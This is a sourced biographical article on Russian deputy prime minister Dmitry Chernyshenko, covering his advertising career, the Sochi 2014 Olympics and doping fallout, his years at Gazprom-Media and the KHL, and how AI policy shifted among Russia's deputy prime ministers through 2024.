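# Dmitry Chernyshenko: from the Sochi Olympics and Gazprom-Media to Russia's AI policy

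## Engineering, advertising and the Sochi Olympics, 1968–2014

Dmitry Chernyshenko trained as a systems engineer, made his career in advertising and then organised the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He has been a deputy prime minister of Russia, a mostly supervisory job, since January 2020. Under the government's rules of procedure, *О Регламенте Правительства Российской Федерации и Положении об Аппарате Правительства Российской Федерации* (2004), deputies handle particular areas of government business, coordinate the ministries and agencies, and see that these carry out the decisions of the president and the cabinet. The prime minister assigns policy areas, ministries and national projects (multi-year federal spending programmes with set targets) to each deputy in a document called the distribution of duties. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the current one, which covers eleven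 deputies, on 30 October 2026. According to Агентство «Москва», in *Мишустин утвердил распределение обязанностей между вице-премьерами*, Chernyshenko's share includes artificial intelligence policy and the national projects for youth, tourism and the digital transformation of the state. Since 26 November he has also co-chaired the presidential commission on AI, as the business daily Коммерсантъ reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026).

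A Russian ministry can answer to different deputy prime ministers on different subjects. Under the division of duties in May 2024, summarised in Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024), the Economic Development Ministry answered to Chernyshenko on tourism and to another deputy, Dmitry Patrushev, on greenhouse gas emissions. Chernyshenko's duties also included universities, schools, sport, the mass media, relations with religious organisations and the development of the Volga region. A deputy can therefore gain or lose a whole field of policy without changing jobs, and AI policy has moved between deputies in this way.

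Parliament's part in choosing deputy prime ministers is recent. When Chernyshenko first took office, the prime minister recommended them and the president appointed them. The constitutional amendments of July 2020 added a vote by the State Duma, the lower house, between these two steps, as Hasegawa explains in *Russia's Constitutional Reform in the Second Putin Administration* (2023). The president must now appoint the people the Duma approves, but if it rejects the prime minister's candidates three times, the president can choose from among them without its consent. Chernyshenko went through the new procedure in May 2024, when he presented a programme and took questions from members. These hearings are not very adversarial. At his, the chairman of the Duma's science committee told the chamber that the programme matched the president's goals, Interfax (2024) reported.

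### Stankin and Media Arts

Chernyshenko studied at Stankin, a Moscow institute that trained engineers for the machine-tool industry. He qualified as a systems engineer with a degree in computer-aided design, according to a biography that the Internet Governance Forum, a discussion forum convened by the United Nations, published for one of its meetings. Mishustin received a systems engineering diploma from the same institute in 1989 and stayed for postgraduate work until 1992, TASS reports in *Mikhail Mishustin's biography*. Mishustin is only two years older, so the two men probably overlapped there, but a shared institute is thin evidence that they knew each other.

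Chernyshenko was born on 20 September 1968, but sources disagree about where. *Dmitry Chernyshenko*, a profile from the Russian International Olympic University in Sochi, gives Sochi as his birthplace. OpenSanctions, a database that collates governments' sanctions lists, gives Saratov, on the Volga. The profile is the more official source, since Chernyshenko was deputy chairman of the university's board of trustees and presumably had some say in the text. But a Sochi birthplace was also convenient for the head of the city's Olympic bid, and several entries in the sanctions data give Saratov, so neither birthplace can be relied on.

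He did not stay in engineering for long, if he ever practised it. The Internet Governance Forum biography describes him as founder and chief executive of several IT companies that specialised in computer graphics, advertising and sports marketing. That order makes sense for the period, because Soviet law had allowed private cooperatives only since 1988, the advertising industry barely existed, and the new commercial television channels wanted computer animation.

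Chernyshenko's main business was Media Arts. *Expanding our horizons to Russia* (live-production.tv, 2011) includes a biography, credited to the Sochi organisers, according to which he started in advertising in 1989 with an agency that later grew into Media Arts Group. *Dmitriy Chernyshenko*, an investor-data profile from Zonebourse, states that he founded the company in 1993. The dates may both be right, since 1989 refers to the agency and 1993 most likely refers to the company it became. As a single date, 1989 is better supported because RIOU also uses it.

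Zonebourse classes Media Arts as a communications holding, which in advertising usually means several agencies under one owner that together plan a client's campaign, make the advertisements, buy the airtime and stage the events. Its client list is harder to establish. Dmitry Chernyshev, a Moscow advertising man and blogger whose name resembles Chernyshenko's, was a creative director at an agency called Media-Arts from 2003 to 2005, and Speakers Academy's *Dmitry Chernyshev* lists the brands Solodov, Omnilife and Komilfo for those years. The name and city match those of Chernyshenko's agency. If it was the same one, it was doing ordinary consumer-brand work shortly before its founder left for the Olympics. Sports marketing mattered more to Chernyshenko's later career. RIOU credits him with long experience on Russian sports ministry committees, so officials in charge of sport already knew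 him when they needed someone to promote Sochi's Olympic bid.

### The bid

Sochi was not an obvious candidate for the Winter Olympics. It is a subtropical resort on the Black Sea, with mountains about forty kilometres inland, and its bid for the 2002 Winter Games had failed. In July 2005 the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which awards and oversees the Games, eliminated Moscow in the first round of voting for the 2012 Summer Olympics. Sochi entered the race for the 2014 Winter Games the same month.

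Chernyshenko became chief executive of the bid committee that November. A bid committee prepares documents, gathers government guarantees and campaigns for the votes of about a hundred IOC members, who vote in secret and have been barred from visiting candidate cities since the Salt Lake City bribery scandal. His fifteen years of pitching to advertising clients were a reasonable qualification for the campaign. The Kremlin provided the guarantees, which no advertising agency could have supplied.

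He had less than three months before the first written application was due on 1 February 2006. Seven cities applied, and in June the IOC shortlisted Sochi, Salzburg in Austria and Pyeongchang in South Korea. Salzburg had a working winter resort, and Pyeongchang had lost the 2010 Games by only three votes. Sochi had almost no venues, and the bid committee made this its pitch. Under the slogan "Gateway to the Future", it argued that Russia had lost most of its high-altitude training centres when the Soviet Union broke up, so a vote for Sochi would create a winter sports region where none existed. The federal government backed the promise with a development programme of about $12 billion.

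The final vote took place in Guatemala City on 4 July 2007. The Russians brought in a temporary ice rink, and President Vladimir Putin came and addressed the session in English, which he seldom does in public. Pyeongchang led the first round with 36 votes to Sochi's 34, and Salzburg was eliminated with 25. Sochi won the second round 51 to 47.

Credit for the result is hard to divide. Sochi gained seventeen votes between the rounds and Pyeongchang eleven, so the race was decided by members whose first choice was another city. If three members had changed their minds, the Games would have gone to Korea. With a margin that thin, the president's appearance, the twelve billion dollars, the campaign or almost anything else could have been decisive. In December 2007 Chernyshenko received the Order of Honour, a state decoration, for the victory.

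### What the organising committee ran, and what it did not

The Russian Olympic Committee, the federal sports agency and the city of Sochi set up the organising committee on 2 October 2007 to prepare and run the Games. Chernyshenko led it until after they ended, under a supervisory board headed by Alexander Zhukov, president of the Russian Olympic Committee. The Kremlin could make its views known through the board, which included the sports minister Vitaly Mutko, the president's press secretary Dmitry Peskov and the metals magnate Vladimir Potanin, whose holding company was building the ski resort at Rosa Khutor.

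The committee signed up sponsors, sold tickets, recruited and trained some 25,000 volunteers, and sent the torch around the country, to the North Pole and to the space station. It was also responsible for the ceremonies and the daily running of 98 events. Other organizations handled construction. Olympstroy, a state corporation created for the purpose in the autumn of 2007, built or oversaw most of the venues. The state railway company built the road and rail line from the coast to the mountains, the most expensive item at more than eight billion dollars. Gazprom, Sberbank and Potanin's Interros built resorts and facilities, largely with loans from the state development bank. From 2008, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Kozak supervised the whole project.

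So Chernyshenko did not control the building budget or award the contracts, and accounts that say he spent fifty billion dollars are wrong. According to RIOU, however, from November 2007 he was deputy chairman of the supervisory board that was supposed to oversee Olympstroy, the corporation that awarded the contracts.

Chernyshenko's advertising background was most clearly useful in selling sponsorships. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the committee sold the telecommunications category to MegaFon and Rostelecom for a combined 260 million dollars. Rosneft, Aeroflot, Sberbank, Russian Railways and Volkswagen's Russian arm also signed. The IOC later put domestic sponsorship at about 1.2 billion dollars, a record for a Winter Games at the time. Ticket sales brought in about 200 million, and the IOC contributed 833 million in cash and services. Together these came to about 2.2 billion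 dollars, compared with an operating budget of about 1.5 billion in the bid documents. In 2015 the IOC reported that the committee had finished with a surplus of about 53 million.

These are good numbers, but a good part of the money came from companies under state control: Rosneft, Aeroflot, Sberbank, Rostelecom and Russian Railways. Their managers probably did not feel free to decline. Chernyshenko liked to point out that the committee lived on commercial income, and in the narrow sense it largely did. But the income is weaker evidence of salesmanship than the same sum would have been in Vancouver or Salt Lake City.

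The Games ran from 7 to 23 February 2014, with 2,865 athletes from 88 countries. They went well operationally. The mishap most viewers remember happened at the opening ceremony, when one of five giant snowflakes failed to unfold into an Olympic ring. Dancers at the closing ceremony recreated the mistake on purpose.

### The cost and the other complaints

Estimates of what the Games cost vary widely because people with an interest in the answer have counted different things. The highest figure came from the government. In February 2013 Kozak put total spending, including roads, railways, power stations, sewers and hotels, at about 1.5 trillion roubles, then roughly fifty billion dollars. That was four times the cost of the programme that had accompanied the bid. In January 2014 Putin gave a figure of 214 billion roubles, about six and a half billion dollars, counting only what he regarded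 as Olympic construction. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues at Oxford, who compare the Games on a common basis, later estimated about 22 billion dollars for venues and operations, excluding the wider infrastructure. Their figure is probably the most useful of the three for comparing Sochi with other host cities, and by that measure too it was the most expensive Winter Olympics to date.

Chernyshenko always responded to the fifty billion figure by saying that it combined the cost of the Games, which was the committee's operating budget, with investment in a region that would use the roads and power lines for decades. This is partly fair, since a city's new sewers aren't normally counted as a cost of a sporting event. But the railway up to the mountains, at that price and on that deadline, would hardly have existed without the Olympics, and the bid had used this construction as its selling point.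 It is awkward to exclude the infrastructure from the cost of the Olympics in 2013 after presenting it as an Olympic achievement in 2007.

The argument also leaves out where the money went. In 2013 Boris Nemtsov, a Sochi-born opposition politician and former deputy prime minister, published a pamphlet with Leonid Martynyuk that put theft and waste at 25 to 30 billion dollars. They based the figure mainly on a comparison with overruns at earlier Games, so it is an estimate of excess rather than a tally of proven thefts. The authorities also treated the problem as real. In February 2013 Putin inspected the ski jump and was told on camera that its price had risen from 1.2 to 8 billion roubles. Within days he had the Russian Olympic Committee vice-president responsible for it removed from his posts. None of this has led to an accusation that Chernyshenko took money, and the disputed contracts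 were not his committee's.

Human Rights Watch documented that some employers on Olympic projects had left migrant workers unpaid or kept their passports, and that families had lost their homes to construction. Those employers were contractors to Olympstroy and the investors. The criticism that involved Chernyshenko directly was about free speech. In June 2013 Russia banned what the law calls propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations to minors, and activists abroad called for a boycott. Chernyshenko said everyone would be welcome in Sochi whatever their orientation. Then, less than two weeks before the opening, he told reporters that athletes should not raise matters unrelated to sport at press conferences, but could use a designated protest area in the town. The area was in a park several miles from the Olympic venues. The IOC corrected him almost at once, saying that athletes could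 say what they liked at press conferences and that the restriction applied to competition sites and medal ceremonies.

None of this hurt him in Russia. The IOC gave him the Olympic Order, and the International Paralympic Committee gave him its equivalent. His work had reportedly pleased Putin (The Moscow Times, 2014), and by the end of 2014 he had become president of the Kontinental Hockey League and had been appointed to run Gazprom-Media.

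### Doping, and the honours withdrawn

His reputation lasted less well abroad. In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the anti-doping laboratory at the Sochi Games, told the *New York Times* how he had helped Russian athletes to cheat there. He said he had passed their urine samples at night through a hole in the laboratory wall to men from the security service, who opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that the urine could be replaced with clean urine collected months before. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for the World Anti-Doping Agency, confirmed the substance of the account. The IOC then set up its own inquiry under Samuel Schmid, a former president of Switzerland, which concluded in December 2017 that the anti-doping system in Russia had been systematically manipulated.

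On 5 December 2017, acting on Schmid's report, the IOC's Executive Board suspended the Russian Olympic Committee and let Russian athletes compete at the 2018 Winter Games only as neutrals. It barred Mutko, the sports minister in 2014, and his former deputy Yuri Nagornykh from all future Olympics. It also removed Chernyshenko from the IOC's coordination commission for Beijing 2022, which monitored preparations for those Winter Games.

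The Board's decision to remove Chernyshenko identified him by his former post, as chief executive of the Sochi organising committee, and attributed no act to him. It did not say that he had ordered the swapping of samples, taken part in it or known about it, and it did not ban him from the Olympics, as it did Mutko. Descriptions of the removal as a penalty for his "involvement" in the doping scheme therefore go further than the published decision. The laboratory's staff answered to the sports ministry's side of the system and the men behind the wall to the security service, and he commanded neither. But his committee was responsible for secure doping control at the Games, and that security had failed badly. The IOC probably felt it could not keep the head of those Games as an adviser to a later host, whether or not he had known about the scheme.

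On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the IOC Executive Board withdrew the Olympic Order from Putin, Kozak and Chernyshenko. It cited the Russian government's breach of the Olympic Truce and earlier violations of the Olympic Charter. The measure applied to holders of the order who now had important positions in that government, so Chernyshenko lost his as a sitting deputy prime minister, not for anything he had done in Sochi. The International Paralympic Committee withdrew its own order from him on 2 March. Chernyshenko replied that Russia had always considered sport to be beyond politics and that others kept dragging sport into it.

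## Running Gazprom-Media and the hockey league, 2014–2020

Chernyshenko stopped being president of the Sochi organising committee on 11 August 2014, and within five months he had three new jobs. In October he became head of Volga Group, an investment company owned by a billionaire close to Putin. He became president of the Russian-based Kontinental Hockey League (KHL) in November and chief executive of the media holding Gazprom-Media in January 2015. The league and the media holding both depended on state companies, so his standing with Putin after Sochi probably mattered as much as his management record.

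### Volga Group

The billionaire was Gennady Timchenko. Interfax's *Former Sochi-2014 committee president heads Timchenko's Volga Group* (2014) lists his holdings through the company, including 23% of the gas producer Novatek, 15.3% of the petrochemicals company Sibur and 63% of the construction group Stroytransgaz. After the annexation of Crimea, the United States had sanctioned Timchenko as a member of Putin's "inner circle", and AP's *Sochi organizer takes job in business* notes that Volga Group was under sanctions too.

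The company said Chernyshenko would check how well its investments performed, set common management standards and look for new opportunities. Sources at the group told the daily Kommersant that this was a real change, because Timchenko had previously made the important decisions himself and left his managers to carry them out. Probably little came of this, because Gazprom-Media announced that it had hired Chernyshenko less than three months after his appointment, which RIOU dates to 1 October. He most likely left Volga Group around the time he started at Gazprom-Media, but the exact date is unclear.

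### The hockey league

Timchenko was also chairman of the KHL's board, which appointed Chernyshenko president of the league at a meeting in Sochi on 28 November 2014. Chernyshenko therefore worked under Timchenko in two jobs at once. The Timchenko Foundation also lists Timchenko as president of SKA, a St Petersburg club that plays in the league.

The previous president, Alexander Medvedev, was a deputy chairman of Gazprom. The league had 28 teams in seven countries and relied heavily on money from state-owned companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Olympic Organizer Takes Over Russian Hockey League* (2014). Putin wanted a strong league as the basis for a strong national team. But Spartak Moscow and Lev Prague, a finalist the season before, had collapsed financially, and the war in eastern Ukraine had forced Donbass Donetsk to suspend operations.

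Chernyshenko brought in Alexei Krasnov, a senior vice-president of the Sochi committee, when the league replaced its executive board. At the same meeting, the league cancelled that season's Nadezhda Cup, a tournament for teams that missed the playoffs (KHL, 2014). Money remained the league's main problem. In May 2017, Chernyshenko spoke about the clubs' financial viability at a meeting of Putin's sports council in Krasnodar on state funding for teams and athletes (KHL, 2017). The league grew to 29 teams in 2016, when it added a Chinese club, Kunlun Red Star, then shrank to 24 by the 2019–20 season as weaker clubs dropped out or lost their places.

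This contraction was probably sensible, since keeping insolvent teams in a league mostly leaves players unpaid. It also shows that little of the original ambition to build an international league had survived. When Chernyshenko left, Timchenko praised him for making the league more attractive to investors and spectators, but Timchenko was not a neutral judge, having chaired the board that hired him. Chernyshenko's successor, Alexei Morozov, kept the seven-year development strategy introduced under Chernyshenko and said at his own re-election that the league had carried it out successfully (KHL, 2024).

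Chernyshenko's KHL presidency ended when he joined the government in January 2020. The board unanimously chose Morozov, a former international forward who had run the junior league, to replace him, and the KHL (2020) announced the change on 14 February. Morozov said that Timchenko and Chernyshenko had together suggested him for the job. Some biographies, such as RIOU's, still list Chernyshenko as president of the KHL and head of Gazprom-Media as well as deputy prime minister, though he has held neither of the first two jobs since 2020.

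### Gazprom-Media and its owners

Gazprom-Media was the largest of the three jobs. Its board hired Chernyshenko in December 2014 to replace Mikhail Lesin, a former press minister who had resigned that month, citing family reasons. His three-year contract began on 13 January 2015, according to The Moscow Times' *Sochi Olympics Chief Named Head of Russia's Gazprom Media* (2014). He stayed for five years, so the owners must have extended it.

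The holding began in 2001, when Gazprom seized most of Vladimir Gusinsky's media empire, including NTV, a national television channel that then criticised the Kremlin. Gazprom got the entertainment channel TNT, the satellite operator NTV-Plus and the talk radio station Ekho Moskvy in the same way. In 2014, under Lesin, the holding bought Profmedia, adding the channels TV-3, 2x2 and Friday! and a group of music radio stations led by Avtoradio. By the time Chernyshenko arrived, it also had film and comedy production companies, the magazine publisher Seven Days, the video site Rutube and its own business selling airtime to advertisers.

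The state's stake in Gazprom-Media was indirect. Gazprombank owned the holding, and the bank's two largest shareholders were Gazfond, a pension fund with 46.92%, and Gazprom, with 41.73%. State bodies and companies held 50.23% of Gazprom, which gave the state only about a fifth of Gazprom-Media through Gazprom. That figure understates the state's control. Gazprom's chief executive, Alexei Miller, chaired the holding's board, and the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Media Capture in Russia* (2023) describes the state as the primary beneficiary of the country's three media giants, Gazprom-Media, National Media Group and the state broadcaster VGTRK.

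In 2016 Gazprom-Media acquired 7.5% of National Media Group, which has a minority stake in Channel One, the country's best-known channel. State Media Monitor's *National Media Group* (2025) traces the group's origins to interests around Bank Rossiya and the insurer Sogaz, among others. Volga Group had stakes in both Bank Rossiya and Sogaz when Chernyshenko ran it. He was moving among businesses with overlapping owners, so he can't have had full control over purchases or alliances as chief executive.

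### Match TV

His most visible project was a free sports channel. The business outlet RBK reported in April 2015 that VGTRK might hand its channel Russia-2 to Gazprom-Media. On 2 June Chernyshenko announced the plan at a meeting of Putin's sports council, and Putin approved it. iSportConnect's *Putin Approves Gazprom Sports TV Channel* (2015) reported that Chernyshenko presented the channel as a response to the interest in sport that the Sochi Games had created, and that he hoped to build what he called a "360 degree" sports business across television and the internet.

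Later that month Putin ordered the government to set up the channel with Gazprom, VGTRK, the Russian Olympic Committee and a sports production company (Forrester, 2015, *Putin confirms Russian FTA sports channel*). In July he signed a decree giving the new channel Russia-2's place in the first multiplex, the package of channels that every digital viewer in the country receives free. No private broadcaster could have arranged this for itself. The channel existed because Putin wanted it, though Chernyshenko can take credit for the business plan and for running the launch.

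Match TV went on air on 1 November 2015 with the television presenter Tina Kandelaki as general producer. The first hockey match it showed was between Dynamo and Spartak, and the KHL moved two of Spartak's other games to make room for it. This was convenient for Chernyshenko, who ran both the league and the broadcaster, but holding both jobs was also a conflict of interest, since a league normally wants the highest price for its matches and a broadcaster the lowest. The Russian Premier League reported that the editorial council of Nash Futbol, a channel covering the domestic football championship, also elected him its chairman.

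The channel was expensive. A slide deck by Ryabov, Mosunov and Khambabaev on the website of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, apparently student work from about 2019, says that Gazprom-Media paid VGTRK 9.3 billion roubles for frequencies, equipment, cable channels, some sports rights and the website Sportbox.ru. It adds another 6.5 billion for showing sports events. The deck gives no sources, so these sums are best taken as rough, but together they would equal about 30% of the holding's 2012 revenue. The deck lists the deal under political transactions and describes it as help for the state.

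Match TV was slow to attract viewers. At the end of 2016 it had 3.2% of the audience among men aged 25 to 59, less than Russia-2 had drawn. It had already dismissed about half its commentators in January 2016. In October 2017 the holding put the channel under its entertainment television division, run by the TNT executive Artur Janibekyan, and many more staff lost their jobs as the division took over finance, legal work and programming. The company said it wanted to cut management costs. A share of 5.3% among men aged 14 to 59 in larger cities on one day in March 2019 suggests some recovery, though a single day's figure can depend on who was playing.

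### Advertising and the accounts

Before Chernyshenko ran Gazprom-Media, a major seller of advertising, he had worked on the buying side. Kommersant reported that his old company, Media Arts, had been among Russia's ten largest advertising groups by the amount it bought. He is said to have sold his stake when he left for the Sochi bid in 2005. Advertising brought in 80% of Gazprom-Media's revenue in 2012, according to The Moscow Times (2013).

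Video International once sold 71% of Russian television advertising, and Gazprom-Media's sales house was its closest competitor. The Moscow Times' *2 New Players Enter TV Ad Market* explains that a law ended Video International's dominance by limiting any seller to 35% of the market from the end of 2010. The market fell by about 14% in the recession year of 2015, and in 2016 Gazprom-Media, Channel One, VGTRK and National Media Group set up a joint seller, the National Advertising Alliance. Sergei Vasilyev, from Video International, ran it.

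The alliance restored much of the concentration that the cap had been meant to end. Broadcasters gained bargaining power over advertisers, who now had to deal with one seller for most of the big channels. The benefit to Gazprom-Media was less clear. According to the student slide deck, its sales house, one of its main assets, was in effect absorbed by its old rival. That description is fair, but the holding could still have gained overall if airtime sold for higher prices. Chernyshenko took Gazprom-Media into the arrangement, but he could not have created it alone, because it needed the consent of four groups, including the wholly state-owned VGTRK.

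It is harder to establish whether the company made more money under him, because the most usable group figures fall outside his tenure. In 2012 Gazprom-Media had revenue of 52.3 billion roubles, and Profmedia, which it had yet to buy, had 20.2 billion. Gazprom's media segment had revenue of 163.5 billion in 2024, and revenue of 173.2 billion and a loss of 14.8 billion in 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *Gazprom Media*. The 2024 revenue was slightly more than double the combined 2012 figure. Consumer prices rose by about as much, so there may have been little real growth, though the accounts don't cover exactly the same businesses. These figures also don't show how revenue changed between 2015 and 2019. A revenue figure of 126 million dollars for 2017 circulates online, but it almost certainly describes the parent company alone, since the group had taken in 1.6 billion dollars in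 2012.

### Editorial independence

NTV had lost its independence long before Chernyshenko arrived. During the elections of 2011 and 2012, it ran documentaries meant to discredit Putin's opponents. In April 2016, a few months before parliamentary elections, it broadcast secretly filmed footage of the opposition politician Mikhail Kasyanov in a private apartment. The broadcast seems to continue the channel's earlier practice, and it is not known whether Chernyshenko had any part in the decision to air it. But he ran the company that owned NTV, and the channel did not become more independent in his five years there.

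Ekho Moskvy, about two-thirds owned by Gazprom-Media, was the awkward exception because it gave airtime to the government's critics. Its editor, Alexei Venediktov, had fought openly with Lesin over the dismissal of a presenter, and rumours about the station's future continued after Lesin left. In September 2015 Venediktov wrote on Twitter that Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the state news group Rossiya Segodnya, was about to take over NTV. The group's agency RIA Novosti then published a story about a possible merger of Ekho with the magazine Snob. Litvinova (2015), in *Russian State Media Merger Rumor Prompts Industry Mudslinging*, called both claims unsubstantiated, and neither came true. Ekho stayed on air throughout Chernyshenko's tenure and closed only in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. He deserves some credit for leaving it alone, but the Kremlin also found the station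 useful as proof that critical media existed, and he could hardly have protected it against the Kremlin's wishes.

The entertainment channels had political limits too. In December 2019 TNT began showing *Servant of the People*, the comedy in which Volodymyr Zelensky played a president before he was elected president of Ukraine. Viewers noticed that a joke touching on Putin was missing, and TNT dropped the series after three episodes. The channel said it had meant the broadcast only as an advertisement for its online service, where people could watch the rest. This is possible, and the service did carry the series, but it doesn't explain why the joke was missing.

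State Media Monitor now classes the holding as editorially aligned with the state, and cites Reporters Without Borders on the presidential administration's instructions to major media about what to cover. That assessment describes the years after Chernyshenko, when controls were much tighter. His successor, Alexander Zharov, moved to Gazprom-Media in late March 2020 from Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, which he had turned from a licensing office into an internet censor, according to Meduza's *The rise of Andrey Lipov* (2020).

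### The digital businesses

Running Gazprom-Media's internet companies was the closest Chernyshenko came to technology policy before joining the government. In 2015 the board approved a strategy to 2021 that called for growth in online video and video advertising, and for a single digital system to distribute the holding's programmes. This was sensible for a television company that was losing younger viewers to YouTube.

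The holding's main step was to combine Rutube in 2016 with Pladform, a network that placed licensed video on other Russian websites and sold advertising around it. This let Rutube, whose own site was far behind YouTube, earn money from viewers who never visited it. In 2018 the holding launched TNT-Premier, a subscription service that carried its own series. Vokrug TV, a listings site that the company rebuilt in 2017 as a film and television database, had 8.4 million monthly users that year. The technology division also included Gazprom-Media Digital, which sold video advertising, and a systems integrator, which assembled and maintained computer systems for clients.

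Chernyshenko had managed companies that handled large audiences, streaming and advertising data, and he had seen what it costs a Russian platform to compete with an American one. That experience is relevant for a minister dealing with the digital economy, but he gained it as a commercial executive who bought, merged and financed such companies while specialists ran the technology.

There is no sign that Chernyshenko worked on artificial intelligence at Gazprom-Media. His known decisions there concerned channels, rights, mergers and sales. The biography published by the Internet Governance Forum covers his five years at the holding in one line and mentions no AI project, though a text that short would probably leave out a minor one. Some of his companies may well have used machine learning as a tool in their advertising and video businesses, since online advertising and video recommendation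 often rely on it.

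## How AI policy entered, left and returned to the portfolio, 2020–2026

Given that background, AI is unlikely to have been the reason for Chernyshenko's appointment to the government. On 15 January 2020 Putin announced plans to change the constitution, and Dmitry Medvedev's cabinet resigned the same day. Mishustin, who had run the Federal Tax Service for ten years, became prime minister, and Putin approved his ministers on 21 January. The previous cabinet had taken almost two months to form. Domańska (2020) argues in *Nowy rząd Rosji* that the speed showed the Kremlin had prepared the changes in advance. Only three deputy prime ministers kept their posts, and about half of the ministers lost theirs.

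### The government of January 2020

Analysts quickly called the new cabinet technocratic, meaning it was mostly made up of administrators with no political following of their own. Stanovaya (2020), in *Russia's New Government Is Its Least Political Yet*, pointed out that it was the first government under Putin without any of his old friends. All the newly appointed deputies were under 55. She thought the ministers could work with any of the rival groups around the president because they belonged to none of them.

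Putin had practical reasons to want such people. The national projects were behind schedule, household incomes were falling, and the old government had failed to spend all of its budget. *Who's who in the new Russian government* (Aris, 2020) puts the underspending in 2019 at 1.1 trillion roubles, or 5.8% of the annual budget. It also quotes a more political explanation from Dmitry Badovsky, head of a Moscow research foundation, who told the newspaper Vedomosti that Putin had taken politics out of the cabinet so that nobody would look for a successor in it.

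Stanovaya and Aris both wrongly expected this government to see Russia through to a transfer of power in 2024. The constitutional amendments let Putin stand again, he won in March 2024, and Mishustin is still prime minister.

The label "technocrat" fits Chernyshenko only loosely. He had never worked in a ministry, and he had personal ties to both men who decided on his appointment. Putin had noticed him during the Sochi project. According to Stanovaya, he was also a friend of Mishustin, who sat on the board of the hockey club CSKA Moscow while Chernyshenko ran the league, and the two had neighbouring dachas outside Moscow. These links are much better evidence of a connection than the fact that both men studied at Stankin.

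No official explanation of the choice seems to exist. The most likely reason is that both men trusted him and that the government, whose main problem was late projects, needed someone who had finished a very large project by a fixed deadline.

### How AI came into his duties

Early reports suggested that Chernyshenko would not handle technology. Two days after the appointment, Stanovaya described him as the deputy prime minister for culture, tourism and sport. Aris reported that the news site The Bell expected digital policy to go to Alexei Overchuk, who had worked under Mishustin on the tax service's successful computer systems.

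Mishustin decided otherwise in his first distribution of duties, which the government published on 29 January. Interfax's *Borisov to oversee industry, fuel-and-energy sector, national defense* has the same date. Overchuk got international relations and Eurasian integration. According to Aris's summary, Chernyshenko got the digital economy, innovation, the media, culture, tourism and sport. Tatyana Golikova, the deputy prime minister for social policy, got science, and Yury Borisov got defence, the arms programme and the electronics industry.

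That summary does not mention artificial intelligence by name. AI was part of Chernyshenko's digital economy brief because the government ran its AI spending through the Digital Economy national programme. When he took over digital policy in January 2020, he also took over most of the work of carrying out the national AI strategy, which Putin had adopted only three months earlier.

On 25 July 2022, Mishustin explicitly assigned responsibility for critical technologies at a meeting with his deputies. He put Chernyshenko in charge of artificial intelligence, quantum computing and software for high-performance computing, according to Interfax's *Belousov to supervise development of new-generation transport* (2022). Other deputies took some of the technologies that AI depends on. Andrei Belousov, the first deputy prime minister, took intelligent control systems in industry, and Denis Manturov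 took 5G networks and electronic components. A project to run factory machines with AI on Russian chips could therefore have fallen under all three.

Other parts of the portfolio also changed between 2020 and the spring of 2024. By then Chernyshenko oversaw science and higher education, which had initially been Golikova's responsibility, and she oversaw culture.

The European Union sanctioned Chernyshenko at the end of February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The EU said that, as the deputy prime minister in charge of tourism, he was responsible for the government's promotion of tourism in annexed Crimea. Other Western governments also sanctioned him, broadly for being a senior member of the Russian government. None of them cited his work on AI as a reason.

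### The division of May 2024

Putin began a new term in May 2024, and the cabinet had to resign so that he could appoint another. Mishustin sent his proposals to the State Duma on 11 May. His press secretary, Boris Belyakov, explained them in a government statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished in English. Digital development and communications were to pass from Chernyshenko to Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister and chief of the government staff, which prepares cabinet decisions and checks whether ministries carry them out. He would oversee the digital transformation of public administration, the main sectors of the economy and social services.

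Belyakov gave two reasons. He said the IT industry had grown fast under Chernyshenko despite sanctions and now needed to put the platforms it had built into use. He also said Grigorenko, who had already been responsible for digitalising public administration, had experience of introducing large IT systems.

The second reason is fair. Grigorenko had been a deputy head of the tax service, whose computer systems were the model for much of what Mishustin wanted to do elsewhere. The first is less convincing, because rapid growth under one supervisor is not an obvious reason to bring in another. A better explanation is probably that making a ministry adopt a system it did not ask for requires authority over that ministry. A chief of staff who controls the flow of government business has more of that authority than a deputy responsible for a list of sectors. Grigorenko had also worked under Mishustin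 for years, which may have helped.

In exchange, Chernyshenko gained the Education Ministry, which runs school policy, and the federal youth agency. Belyakov presented this as a single system of upbringing and education from kindergarten to university, along with sport and tourism. Two days later the Duma approved Chernyshenko by 432 votes to none. The speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, named science, universities and education as Chernyshenko's strategic areas, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Chernyshenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024).

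The final distribution of duties, on 20 May, left him part of AI policy. According to Interfax, his continuing duties included support for AI research and development, the training of AI specialists, innovation, science and higher education. He continued to oversee the Ministry of Digital Development only on mass media matters. He oversaw the national projects for science and universities, education, and tourism.

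Belyakov's statement did not mention AI when it described Grigorenko's new field. But most use of AI takes place in the digital transformation of government and industry, so responsibility for that use went to Grigorenko as well. On paper, this left Chernyshenko in charge of making AI, with responsibility for the laboratories and students, and Grigorenko in charge of its use by ministries and companies.

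This line was awkward to draw because developers improve AI systems with data from the people who use them, and a company that trains a large model usually sells it too. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's main AI developers, was on both sides from the beginning.

### Grigorenko becomes the main AI official

In practice, responsibility for AI shifted towards Grigorenko. In August 2024 Bashinform (2024), a news agency in the Volga region of Bashkortostan, listed the fields in which each deputy was to secure technological independence. Grigorenko's were digital transformation and the development of AI, and the latter seems very close to the research and development that Chernyshenko had kept in May.

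Mishustin then amended the distribution of duties in December. Grigorenko received the "high-tech areas" of artificial intelligence, quantum computing, quantum communications, mobile networks and new software, according to Interfax's *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024). A high-tech area is a technology that the government develops under an agreement with a large company. Sberbank had signed the agreement for AI in 2019. A July 2022 order had given Chernyshenko responsibility for AI and quantum computing, so the amendment transferred much of what remained of his duties under that order to Grigorenko.

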